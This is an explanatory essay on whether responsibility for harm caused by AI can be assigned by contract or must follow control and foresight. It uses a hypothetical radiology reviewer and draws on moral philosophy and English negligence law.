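# Can liability for AI harms be assigned by agreement, or must it follow control?

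## What it means to be responsible for an AI system's harm

Liability for AI harms is the area of law and ethics that deals with who must answer when an artificial intelligence system injures someone or costs them money. The usual way to find that person is to ask who did it, and whether they knew what they were doing. AI systems make both questions harder. Engineers train them on data instead of writing out each instruction, so nobody can fully predict what they will produce. Many people also shape the result, from programmers and managers to operators and regulators, a difficulty that Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, discuss under its older name, the "problem of many hands". New York City ran into the first difficulty with MyCity, a chatbot for people starting businesses, whose answers included the advice that owners could lawfully take a cut of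 their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, as Farrar (2026) points out in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

Buyers and sellers of AI systems can try to agree by contract, before any harm occurs, who will bear the loss. In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms in which one side promises to reimburse the other for a liability.

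In a hypothetical case, a company (the developer) builds a system that reads medical scans and drafts a report on each one, and a hospital (the deployer) buys and uses it. A reviewer whom the hospital hires on contract must sign each report before it goes to the treating doctor. She signs 400 in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Under her contract, she accepts "sole responsibility" for every report. She signs one report that misses a tumour, and by the time another doctor finds the tumour, the delay has cost the patient 2 million dollars.

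The case does not specify whether a competent reader could have found the tumour in 72 seconds, or what the reviewer knew about how often the system misses tumours. It leaves these facts open because much depends on them. The setting is ordinary. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes AI systems that already sort radiologists' worklists, flag suspected abnormalities and influence their first impression of a scan.

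### Hart's four senses

The word "responsibility" in the reviewer's contract could mean several things. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job (role-responsibility). He was responsible for the wreck because he caused it (causal responsibility). The doctors considered him responsible for his actions because he was sane (capacity-responsibility), and the courts held him responsible for the loss of life (liability-responsibility). Šimo (2025) sets out Hart's terms in *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek*.

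Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Hart used "position" loosely. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, retells his example of two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Their agreement is enough to give each of them a responsibility, and by that measure the clause gives the reviewer one too. That responsibility may be demanding, because many roles make a person responsible for a result as well as for trying. In an example from *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams 2014), a ship's captain has to get the people on board safely to their destination. "Sole responsibility" for every report reads like a similar duty to get the report right.

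A separate question is whether the hospital should have given her this role. Porter and colleagues say a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable role is the human who must take over a self-driving vehicle in an instant. Signing 50 reports an hour may also be unachievable, and it may conflict with the duty to read each scan carefully.

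Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Storms and software can both have it, so the scan-reading system is causally responsible for the missed tumour even though it cannot owe money. Porter and colleagues use a broad test, on which a person is a cause of an event if her conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for it. The reviewer meets this test because no report reaches a treating doctor without a signature. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses a stricter test: the person must have had some control over the system and its outcomes, and the duties assigned to her do not show that she had it. A reviewer who signs a report she could not have corrected meets the first test but not the second. Under both tests, the answer depends on what happened in the reading room, which a contract signed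 months earlier cannot change.

Capacity-responsibility concerns a person's mental abilities, which Hart listed as understanding, reasoning and control of one's own conduct. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, condenses these to grasping the considerations that bear on an action and being able to direct one's behaviour. The reviewer is a competent adult and has all of these abilities. If she complains, it will be that she had no time to use them on this particular scan, but capacity-responsibility concerns only whether she has them.

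Hart held that the other senses of responsibility derive from liability-responsibility. In law it means being open to punishment, an order to compensate, or both. In morality it means being open to blame and perhaps owing amends. Šimo notes that law can extend it further than morality comfortably does, since a legal rule can make people liable whatever they intended, and even for what somebody else did. The everyday example is vicarious liability, such as an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. *What's my role?* (2024) observes that it can arise without any causal contribution from the person who is liable. The hospital's lawyers most likely had liability in mind when they drafted the clause, but the term covers too much, because having to pay compensation is very different from deserving blame for a missed cancer.

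### Payment, answerability, blame and punishment

The duty to pay for the patient's loss is the simplest thing the clause might move, and it is what lawyers usually mean by liability. The money buys the same treatment whoever pays it, so an insurer with no connection to the scan could pay the whole 2 million dollars and leave the patient no worse off than if the reviewer had paid. Contract law then governs who recovers what from whom.

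Answerability means owing the people affected an explanation, and a response such as an apology or repair, whether or not one is to blame. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, separates it from blame with the example of a driver who runs into a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour can fairly demand an explanation, and can resent a shrug, before anyone knows whose fault it was. If the steering on a well-kept car suddenly failed, the explanation clears the driver of blame, but by giving it he accepts that the damage was his to explain. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to give such an account of oneself as the most basic kind of responsibility. He takes up a complaint by the philosopher J. R. Lucas that theorists think too much about blame, even though people often ask who is responsible because they want to know why something happened.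 A patient may want to know this too. The reviewer can account for her 72 seconds, but if anyone can explain why the system missed the tumour, it is probably the developer.

To be blameworthy is to deserve blame for one's own conduct. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* gives three typical conditions: the person could understand and control her behaviour, she did something she was not supposed to do, and what she did caused harm. Johnson's example is a bank's night guard who forgets to check a door and so lets in a burglar. On these conditions, the clause could go a long way towards making the reviewer blameworthy. It gives her a duty that every report be right, so a wrong report breaches that duty, and her sound mind and signature meet the other conditions. Duff describes a common but stricter analysis, which requires that the person had control over the outcome and knew, or could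 reasonably have known, what might follow. A guest who is knocked into a vase by a running child breaks it but is not to blame. If that analysis is right, the 72 seconds matter much more than the wording of the contract.

Punishment is hardship that a court or another authority inflicts for a wrong. A fine and an award of damages can cost the same, but the fine also condemns the person who pays it. For that reason, Duff thinks it unjust to convict people who were not at fault. Legal systems sometimes do so anyway. In English law, a person found drunk on a highway is guilty of an offence even if police officers carried them there. Gardner (2008) explains in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility* that Hart accepted that authorities can punish the innocent, and held that the objection to it has to be a moral one rather than a matter of definition.

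### Stipulation, control and foresight

The clause is a stipulation because it fixes who is responsible by agreement, regardless of what that person could do or know. Declarations and legal rules can also stipulate responsibility. The alternative is to base responsibility on a person's control and foresight.

Control is the power to prevent or change an outcome, including the time, information and authority to use that power. The reviewer has some authority, since she can refuse to sign, but very little time, and how much information she has is an open question. Foresight is knowing, or being reasonably able to know, that harm of that kind might follow. The reviewer has more foresight than control, because anyone who regularly signs scan reports knows that some of them miss tumours, even if nothing suggests that this one does.

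The developer and the hospital fall short too. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, released a draft on AI in January 2026. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the draft defines AI as autonomous technology with an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the output. Unpredictability and opacity make harm harder to foresee for the developer as well as the reviewer. The hospital's control over the output is also limited, but unlike the reviewer, it can hire more reviewers.

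Realism about responsibility holds that facts about an agent, such as control and foresight, settle who is responsible, and that a community's practices can get this wrong. A realist would say that a reviewer who could not have caught the tumour is not to blame for missing it, even if every hospital in the country uses the same clause. Conventionalism holds that people are responsible because of a community's practices and rules, which could have been different. Johnson describes a version in which holding people responsible is a way of pressing them to behave well, so the case for naming the reviewer would depend on the good that the practice does.

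### What a negligence claim needs

The taskforce's final text, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, was published in July 2026 and covers unintentional harm. It does not bind judges. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, it gives two main bases for liability: a party may have assumed responsibility by contract, and where there is no contract, the ordinary principles of negligence will probably apply. The patient never signed the reviewer's contract, so a claim against the reviewer would most naturally be in negligence.

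Negligence is causing harm by failing to take the care the law requires. A&O Shearman's note *AI liability* lists four things the claimant has to prove: duty, breach, causation and loss.

The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care. The hospital and the person who checks its patients' scans would find that hard to deny. The developer has more room to argue that it owed no duty, because it never deals with the patient.

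*Breach* means that the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person doing the same job. If no reasonable reviewer could read a scan properly in 72 seconds, that might excuse this reviewer for missing the tumour. It might also count against her for taking on work at a pace she knew to be unsafe, and against the hospital for arranging it. Going back to unaided human reading would not necessarily protect the hospital. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* warns that a professional could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

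*Causation.* The breach must have caused the harm, and courts ask whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. Burges Salmon reports that the taskforce sees no particular difficulty, in general, in applying this test to AI. A claim can still fail on its facts. Suppose the reviewer spent 20 seconds on the scan instead of 72. If the tumour was too faint for anyone to spot in 72 seconds, her haste made no difference, and the claim that she read too fast fails however careless she was. Her signature was still one of the causes of the report's release, but the test applies to the careless part of her conduct. In a claim against the hospital, the question is instead what a reader with ten minutes would have seen.

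The claimant must have suffered damage, meaning a loss that the law recognises, which here is the 2 million dollars. If the tumour had been harmless, the patient might have had no claim, even though the reading was just as careless.

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so the claimant need not prove breach but must normally still prove causation. Johnson goes too far when she defines it as holding someone liable who has no causal connection to the event. In her own example, a company pays for harm from a defect in its product, despite having done everything possible to make the product safe. The United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products. Burges Salmon thinks the Act is unlikely to cover purely software systems, because the law would probably not class them as goods. The patient might therefore have a strict claim if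 the developer had sold its system inside a scanner, but probably not if the hospital downloaded it.

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) argue in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* that strict liability also assumes some degree of control. They say parents are liable for their children, and manufacturers for their products, because they can prevent harm. They consider the law to have failed when liability falls on the wrong party, such as a human operator who merely happened to be closest. The reviewer may be such an operator, and whether it is fair to name her as the liable party depends on more than her contract.

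The words "sole responsibility" do not determine which of four things the clause can transfer to the reviewer: the duty to pay, the duty to explain, blame, or punishment. They also do not determine whether each transfer holds against the hospital, the developer, the patient, or a court, or under what conditions.

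## The argument that responsibility requires control and foresight

The realist argument for excusing a reviewer who could not have caught the tumour runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could control whether it happened and could foresee that harm of that kind might follow.
2. The person whom the contract names lacked control, foresight or both.
3. Signing the contract did not supply what she lacked.
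4. So she does not deserve blame for the harm, whatever she signed.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. Almost everyone would accept that a signature changes neither the reviewer's eyesight nor the 72 seconds she has. The disputes are over what counts as control and foresight, and whether blame requires them. The conclusion covers only blame, and extending it to payment, explanation or punishment takes further argument.

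### What counts as control

The first premise rests on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle: we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, finds the idea in Kant, who thought that a good will keeps its full worth even if bad luck stops it from achieving anything. Nagel lists involuntary movement, physical force and ignorance of the circumstances as familiar excuses that rest on this idea. The reviewer would plead ignorance, since she did not know the tumour was there.

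Whether the plea works depends on what we blame her for. She had some control over how long she looked, and she controlled whether she signed. If the tumour was too faint to see in the time she had, she could not have told this report from the other 399. Under the principle, we can then blame her for hurrying, if she did, but not for missing the tumour.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a difficulty for defining control as the power to change the outcome. Suppose the reviewer does see the tumour but signs the report anyway, to keep up her numbers. Unknown to her, if she had refused, the hospital's software would have sent the report to a colleague who signs everything. She could not have stopped the report from going out, yet she seems plainly to blame for signing it.

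John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered such cases in 1998 with a weaker requirement, guidance control. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the definition. An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism here is whatever process actually produces the action, such as deliberation or habit. Moderate responsiveness has two parts:

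- *Regular receptivity.* There is a range of possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to act differently and, using the same mechanism, would recognise it. The pattern must also make sense. Someone who buys a concert ticket for 50 dollars, and would see that 5 million is too much but not that 6 million is, fails the test.
- *Weak reactivity.* There is at least one possible situation in which the agent would recognise such a reason and act on it.

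The reviewer's mechanism is her trained way of reading scans at speed. She would refuse to sign a report that says "clear" if the scan showed a large bright mass. The smaller and fainter the tumour, the less likely she is to notice it, which is an understandable pattern. So she passes both parts, and by this definition she has guidance control over every signature, including the one on a report whose error nobody could have found in 72 seconds.

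That seems too harsh, and Todd and Tognazzini show where the definition goes wrong. They imagine a man, Tony, who can see that hurting people is a reason not to slap them, except for one person whose pain he cannot see as a reason. His mechanism is regularly receptive because it works for everyone else, but it is hard to blame him for slapping the one person for whom it fails. One repair they consider requires that the agent could have recognised the reason actually present. The reviewer would then have guidance control only if she could have spotted this tumour in the time she had. Fischer and Ravizza can reach the same result without the repair, because they treat knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility.

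After months at this pace, the reviewer may instead have stopped reading and begun to sign by reflex, so that not even a large bright mass would make her pause. Because such a habit does not respond to reasons, she would lack guidance control when she signs. A realist who still wants to blame her must then look at how the habit formed.

### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

Philosophers call this move tracing. *Tracing the Epistemic Condition* defines it as explaining why a person is responsible for an action that lacks some necessary condition by going back to an earlier action that met it. The usual example is a driver too drunk to steer, who is to blame for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. Tracing is the best reply for a hospital defending the clause on realist terms, because the reviewer chose to take the job, even if she had no control over the missed tumour.

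How well the reply works depends on what she had to foresee when she chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the disagreement with a case in which John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. Some philosophers think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed she might break an arm. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might be hurt. Many writers also ask only what he could reasonably have foreseen, not what he actually believed.

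The reviewer can foresee that she will sign some faulty reports, even if she has no reason to suspect any particular scan. Suppose that one report in 2,000 misses a tumour too faint for her to see at that speed. She signs 2,000 reports over five shifts a week, so she should expect to sign about one such report every week. She could know this when she took the job. Tracing therefore gives some support for holding her responsible if she knew the error rate and the pace and had other work to choose from. That support is much weaker if her hospital kept the error rate from her, or hired her to sign 15 reports an hour and later raised the number to 50.

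Manuel Vargas argues that many apparent cases of tracing fail because the person could not have foreseen the later harm. In his best-known example, a teenager copies the obnoxious boys at his school because they do well with girls. Years later, as a manager, he lays people off callously without noticing that he is being callous. The boy could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. Timpe (2011) replies in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that the problem is much smaller once we look closely at what the knowledge condition requires. The reviewer is an easier case than the teenager, since missed tumours are the risk she was hired to reduce.

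If tracing leads back to the reviewer's decision to take the job, it also leads back to the managers who designed the job. They chose the system, set the pace, and could have measured how many tumours went undetected. If they never measured this, their ignorance may be their own fault, and the clause does not change that. The philosopher Holly Smith calls a choice that leaves a person ignorant in this way a "benighting act".

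Some realists would excuse the managers too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Michael Zimmerman and others hold that ignorance is culpable only if it results from something the person did while fully aware that it was wrong. This view would excuse managers who never thought about error rates, along with most careless people. Critics give the example of a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food. Most people would blame the babysitter. The realist argument is more plausible if its first premise concerns what a person could have known, because otherwise people would be excused for taking risks they never thought about.

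### Whether learning machines leave a gap

Tracing assumes that somebody, at some point, had enough control. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with learning machines there may be no such person. He begins with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer passes control to the operator by describing in the manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for what happens if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But an operator who lacks real control is not responsible. Nobody would blame a NASA technician for losing a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm when each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive.

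Machine learning upsets this arrangement. Engineers can read and correct the rules in a conventional program, but they can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it. If the machine also keeps learning while in use, its behaviour depends on surroundings its makers never saw, and it will make mistakes as part of learning. The manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do, and the operator has no reliable manual. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame or some similar response but no one meets the conditions for it.

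One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. He considers having a human expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, which he calls the "trivial solution". He rejects it because the program was meant for places with no expert, and a clinic that could put an expert beside every machine would not need the machine. The hospital in the reviewer's case uses a cheaper version of this solution, in which an expert checks every report but has only 72 seconds for each.

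Matthias deliberately treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of the article, which weakens his argument. Lack of control may well make blame unjust, but it does not follow that nobody should pay. He himself notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. He is also too quick to dismiss statistical knowledge. He says that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help in deciding who is responsible. But foresight does not require a guarantee. A developer that knows its system misses one tumour in 2,000 can foresee that harm and decide whether to sell the system. And if the developer fixes the system's settings before release, the system does not learn while in use, so the argument about continued learning does not apply.

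*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) traces responsibility to the developer's choices. Every machine learning system is trained towards an objective that some person chose. People also choose the training data, the setting in which the system will work, and whether to keep monitoring it afterwards. Hilbert finds no break in this chain of human intentions, and proposes to grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. One of his examples is an American health algorithm whose designers chose past spending on patients as a stand-in for how ill they were. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same extra care, although nobody intended this.

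In the reviewer's case, someone at the developer decided how heavily to penalise a missed tumour relative to a false alarm, and someone at the hospital set the pace at 50 reports an hour. Both decisions are good places to look for blame. But an unbroken chain of intentions does not amount to control over the result, and Hilbert accepts that unforeseeable behaviour reduces responsibility. If everyone in the chain chose carefully and the system still failed in a way that no test would have revealed, by his method many people would each have a small share of the responsibility or none, which Matthias would call a gap.

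### Many answerable people

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is no responsibility gap because a great many people are responsible, in the sense of answerable. On his view, a person is morally answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck alone. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him, and he owes the parents an account of what happened and of the care he took. Kiener explains this with an idea of John Gardner's. If I had reason to take my children to the beach and didn't, that reason survives as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising.

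When an AI system causes harm, many people meet both of Kiener's conditions. Engineers, testers, regulators, managers and users all contribute, and each has duties to guard against the harm. Kiener denies that answerability shrinks as more people share it. Two people can each be fully responsible for the same death without either being solely responsible. If he is right, the word "sole" in the reviewer's contract is false as a statement about answerability. The reviewer, the developer's engineers and the hospital's managers all owe the patient an explanation, and her signing the contract does not release the others.

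Kiener recognises that having too many answerable people is also a problem, because nobody can practically call them all to account and picking out a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone could step forward and accept responsibility. It is harder to tell whether he has answered Matthias, who objected that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Many people can be answerable for a harm even if nobody is to blame for it. Kiener replies that a community with a fair and workable practice of answering doesn't need blame unless the answers reveal a fault. This is plausible for the lorry driver. It is less plausible for a hospital that made money from a risk it deliberately never measured, but there the answers would probably reveal a fault, and Kiener would allow blame. His view therefore closes the gap in answerability and leaves a gap in blame only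 where nobody was at fault, and a realist thinks blame would be undeserved in those cases anyway.

### Meaningful human control

A different response to the gap is to stop it from opening. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an automated system, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, restate. Under the *tracking* condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if their reasons had been different. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. (Tracing in this sense looks for a suitable person in the chain, whereas the tracing of the drunk driver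 looks for an earlier choice.)

It matters which reasons a system tracks. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores the driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The scan-reading system might likewise respond to every feature of an image but be set up in a way that favours speed over catching cancers. If the hospital could make it more cautious by changing a setting, the system can track the hospital's concern for patients, and the hospital must answer for the setting it chose.

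The reviewer probably does not meet the tracing condition. She may know little about how the system fails, and 72 seconds is too little time for her to reasonably take responsibility for it. Naming her in a contract gives the hospital someone to hold responsible, but the condition requires someone who understands the system. Baum and colleagues make the same distinction when they ask what makes an overseer's role genuine rather than merely assigned on paper. For AI agents that act too fast for anyone to check each step, they propose that the person in charge set rules and stopping points beforehand and review the results afterwards. In a radiology department, the people who could do that are managers and senior doctors.

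Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes that when nobody seems to have had control, responsibility should go first to those who intentionally and voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control, and who expected to benefit personally from doing it. Gong argues that every apparent gap involves at least one such person. The rule applies well to the hospital, whose managers replaced slow human reading with fast checking and expected to save money. The reviewer also expected to benefit, through her wages, but she did not choose the system or set the pace, so she meets at most one of the two conditions.

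Voluntarily giving up control is a ground for blame, at least if the person could see the danger, which makes this half of the rule a form of tracing. The other half, expecting to profit, is a better reason for making someone pay than for blaming them. A charity that installed the same system in a remote clinic, with no gain to itself and no better option for its patients, might have just as much control over the decision but little to answer for morally. "Personal benefit" is also hard to apply to a public hospital, where the savings may go to taxpayers or other patients.

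### Moral luck

The disputes so far have taken the Control Principle for granted. Nagel's essay is the best-known challenge to it, although he does not reject it. He points out that people constantly judge one another for things that depend on luck. If a driver has neglected to have his brakes checked and cannot stop in time when a child runs into the road, he will blame himself terribly. If no child appears, he will have little to blame himself for, though he was just as negligent. Nagel finds this kind of luck in how things turn out, in the situations people face, in their characters, and in the earlier causes of what they do. He thinks that applying the Control Principle consistently would leave almost nothing to judge. But he also thinks we cannot simply drop it, because each time we notice another way someone lacked control, we become less confident in blaming them.

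Two reviewers might both skim each scan in 20 seconds when they could have taken 72. One gets a scan with a visible tumour and the other never does. On a strict reading of the Control Principle, they are equally blameworthy, which few patients would accept.

A realist can concede much of this without losing the argument. Nagel observes that people's judgments of negligence seem to follow the product of how much the person was at fault and how bad the result was. If so, bad luck can increase the blame for a fault, but a person without fault is not to blame, however bad the result. Nagel likewise holds that a lorry driver entirely without fault will feel terrible but need not reproach himself. Moral luck therefore challenges the claim that people are to blame *only* for what they control, but it does not support a contract that blames a reviewer who was not careless at all. Holding people morally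 to account for outcomes regardless of fault would resemble strict liability, which Nagel thinks may be useful in law but seems "irrational as a moral position".

Negligence law depends on luck even more heavily. Zipursky, in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, notes that a negligent driver who hurts someone is liable, while an equally negligent driver who hurts nobody owes nothing. One of the two skimming reviewers might owe 2 million dollars and the other nothing.

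### Vaughan v Menlove

Negligence law also departs from the Control Principle by holding people to a common standard rather than to their own best judgment. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire by itself. He said he would chance it, and later cut a sort of chimney through the rick to cool it. The rick caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he should not be liable if he had honestly used his best judgment, however poor. The court rejected this argument. Chief Justice Tindal said that a rule based on each person's own judgment would be as variable as the length of each person's foot, and he instead required the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

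The farmer is a weak example of someone who could not have done better, since several people had warned him of the danger. But the rule applied to him also makes people liable for failing to take care that they may have been unable to take. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015), the Court of Appeal applied it to a man who set himself alight during a psychotic episode and injured his nephew. The court held that he had been negligent, and that only a condition that entirely eliminated his responsibility would have excused him.

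If the realist's first premise were about liability to pay, these cases would show that English law rejects it. Rather than call the law unjust, a realist would do better to answer that both courts were deciding whether an innocent victim should bear a loss that someone else had caused, not how much blame the defendant deserved. One can think that the nephew should be compensated and that his uncle deserves only pity.

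The objective standard still requires control, but only the control that an ordinary competent person would have had. So if most readers could have found the tumour in 72 seconds but the reviewer could not, because she is slower than her colleagues through no fault of her own, she is liable for an error she was personally unable to avoid.

### Outcome responsibility

Tony Honoré, who wrote *Causation in the Law* with Hart, explains such results with a theory of "outcome responsibility", on which intervening in the world is enough to make a person responsible. Honoré (1998) says that agents are responsible for their conduct because it is theirs and because they have changed the world by it. According to the publisher's description of his collected essays, *Responsibility and Fault* (2002), to act is to take on certain risks, and whether a person also deserves blame or owes compensation is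 an important but secondary question. Honoré compared acting to placing a bet. People take credit for what goes well, even by luck, so it is fair that they should also be responsible for what goes badly. Someone who is clumsier than average loses more of these bets, but normally still wins enough over a lifetime for the system to be fair to him.

The theory fits tort law better than the Control Principle does, because it allows for luck and does not treat every defendant as a wrongdoer. But it covers too much. A *Book Review* of the essays notes that the theory implies people are always responsible, since they are always intervening by action or omission. The doctor who ordered the scan and the technician who took it both intervened, so outcome responsibility alone gives the patient no reason to pursue one of them rather than another.

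The legal philosopher Stephen Perry accepted Honoré's idea but added the condition that the harm must have been avoidable. On his view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she contributed to it, was capable of foreseeing it, and had the ability and opportunity to take steps to avoid it. Even then, she does not automatically owe compensation. Goldberg and Zipursky (2014), in *Tort Law and Responsibility*, describe his work as an effort to harness outcome responsibility for tort law. In *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law* (Perry 1992), he argues for a principle of reparation based on fault. He bases it partly on the idea that voluntary action affects what a person owes, and partly on a comparison between the two people involved: once a loss exists and one of them must bear it, it is fairer for the one who was at fault to do so.

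Honoré would consider the reviewer responsible for the missed tumour whether or not she could have foreseen or avoided the miss, because she signed the report. Perry would consider her responsible only if she could have done both. If the tumour was too faint to see in 72 seconds, she would not be responsible unless she could reasonably have refused to work at that speed. The hospital would find it much harder to avoid responsibility under Perry's condition, because it could foresee that some tumours would be missed and could have allowed more time for each scan. The developer's responsibility would depend on whether a different design or more testing would have caught tumours like this one.

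Perry's avoidability condition is hard to reconcile with *Vaughan v Menlove*. If a defendant could not have foreseen the danger, the condition suggests that he had no duty to repair the loss, yet the court would make him pay. Perhaps courts use ordinary prudence as a stand-in for personal ability because they have no good way to measure it in each defendant. If so, the rule is a workable approximation that is sometimes unfair to the individual.

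### How far the argument reaches

The realist argument is strongest on blame. Moral luck may affect how much blame a careless person deserves, and tracing may reveal earlier carelessness, but neither is a reason to blame someone who was never careless. If the reviewer took the job in reasonable ignorance of the risks and read each scan as well as the time allowed, the clause cannot make her blameworthy. It also cannot relieve the managers of any blame they have earned.

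To cover punishment, the argument needs the further premise that it is unjust to punish people who do not deserve blame. Duff accepts this premise, as do many people who are not realists about anything else. Courts sometimes convict without fault, so the premise gives a reason to criticise some laws but does not describe what all laws require.

Answerability requires much less than control. If Kiener is right, the reviewer owes the patient an account simply because she contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it. Adams defends a similar responsibility for outcomes that need not justify blame or punishment. Adams focuses more on how a person should act after a bad outcome than on how others should treat her. For the reviewer, that might mean telling the patient frankly how little time she had for the review.

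The argument is least secure when applied to payment. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* argues that being responsible for the foreseeable effects of a choice does not settle whether one must compensate anyone for them. Perry's account gives the patient a reason to look first to those who could have avoided the harm, probably the hospital in this case. But it does not forbid someone else to take on the cost, as insurers routinely do without controlling or foreseeing any particular accident. If the reviewer's promise to pay 2 million dollars is objectionable, the reason must be something other than her lack of control, such as the unfairness of the bargain or her inability to find the money.

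## The argument that responsibility is set by social practice

A conventionalist agrees that people usually excuse someone who had no control, but thinks the reviewer's 72 seconds excuse her only if some social practice makes them an excuse. The hospital may hope to extend this idea by arguing that, if people make the rules of responsibility, it and the reviewer may have made one of their own when they signed the contract.

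### Hart's ascriptivism

Hart defended an early form of this view in a 1949 essay. He argued that people use sentences such as "He did it" mainly to accuse, confess or ascribe responsibility, rather than to describe what happened. Duarte d'Almeida sets out the reasoning in *Geach and Ascriptivism* (2016). Someone sees Smith strike a woman and says "Smith hit her", but takes the statement back on learning that Smith was hammering in a nail and she got in his way. Nothing about the blow has changed. Hart concluded that the statement had never merely described the blow, and was closer to a verdict that the facts supported until a defence was raised.

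Hart took the model from contract law. A student who learns that a valid contract needs two parties, an offer and an acceptance must still learn what can defeat a contract that has all of these. Hart called such concepts "defeasible", a word he borrowed from property law. On this model, to say "The reviewer missed the tumour" would be to hold her responsible unless she has a defence, and social practice would decide which defences count. The clause then looks like an attempt to remove her defences in advance.

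George Pitcher objected in 1960 that Hart had chosen a misleading example, because a man who hits a woman has done something wrong or at least seems to have. Most actions need no defence. We don't accuse a reviewer of anything when we say that she drank her coffee. Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, agreed that it would be absurdly solemn to talk of excuses for hundreds of the things people do on purpose.

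Geach also raised a more damaging, logical objection. Suppose a manager says, "If the reviewer is responsible for the error, we may dismiss her." If the manager later adds that she *is* responsible, it follows that the hospital may dismiss her, but only if "responsible" means the same thing in both sentences. In the first sentence the manager does not hold her responsible for anything, so the word's meaning cannot consist in the act of holding someone responsible.

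Hart left the essay out of his 1968 book, citing criticism by Geach and Pitcher, and said in a 1988 interview that it contained "a central mistake". Duarte d'Almeida thinks Hart conceded too much to Geach, because Hart's real argument rested on defeasibility, not on a theory about what speakers do with words. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, says that even the critics liked the part about defeasibility.

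Geach's logical point does not refute conventionalism, whoever is right about Hart. "This note is worth ten pounds" can also follow an "if", and it is true or false, yet the paper would be worth almost nothing without a practice of using money. A conventionalist can accept that "She is responsible" states a fact and say that this fact, like the value of a banknote, depends on social practice.

### Resentment and its excuses

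In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson gave conventionalists a better starting point. He asked whether blame would still make sense if earlier causes determined everything people do. To answer, he looked at how people react to one another instead of searching for a special kind of freedom. Someone who treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me may hurt me as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I will resent only the second person. Resentment and gratitude are examples of what Strawson called "reactive attitudes", which are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions.

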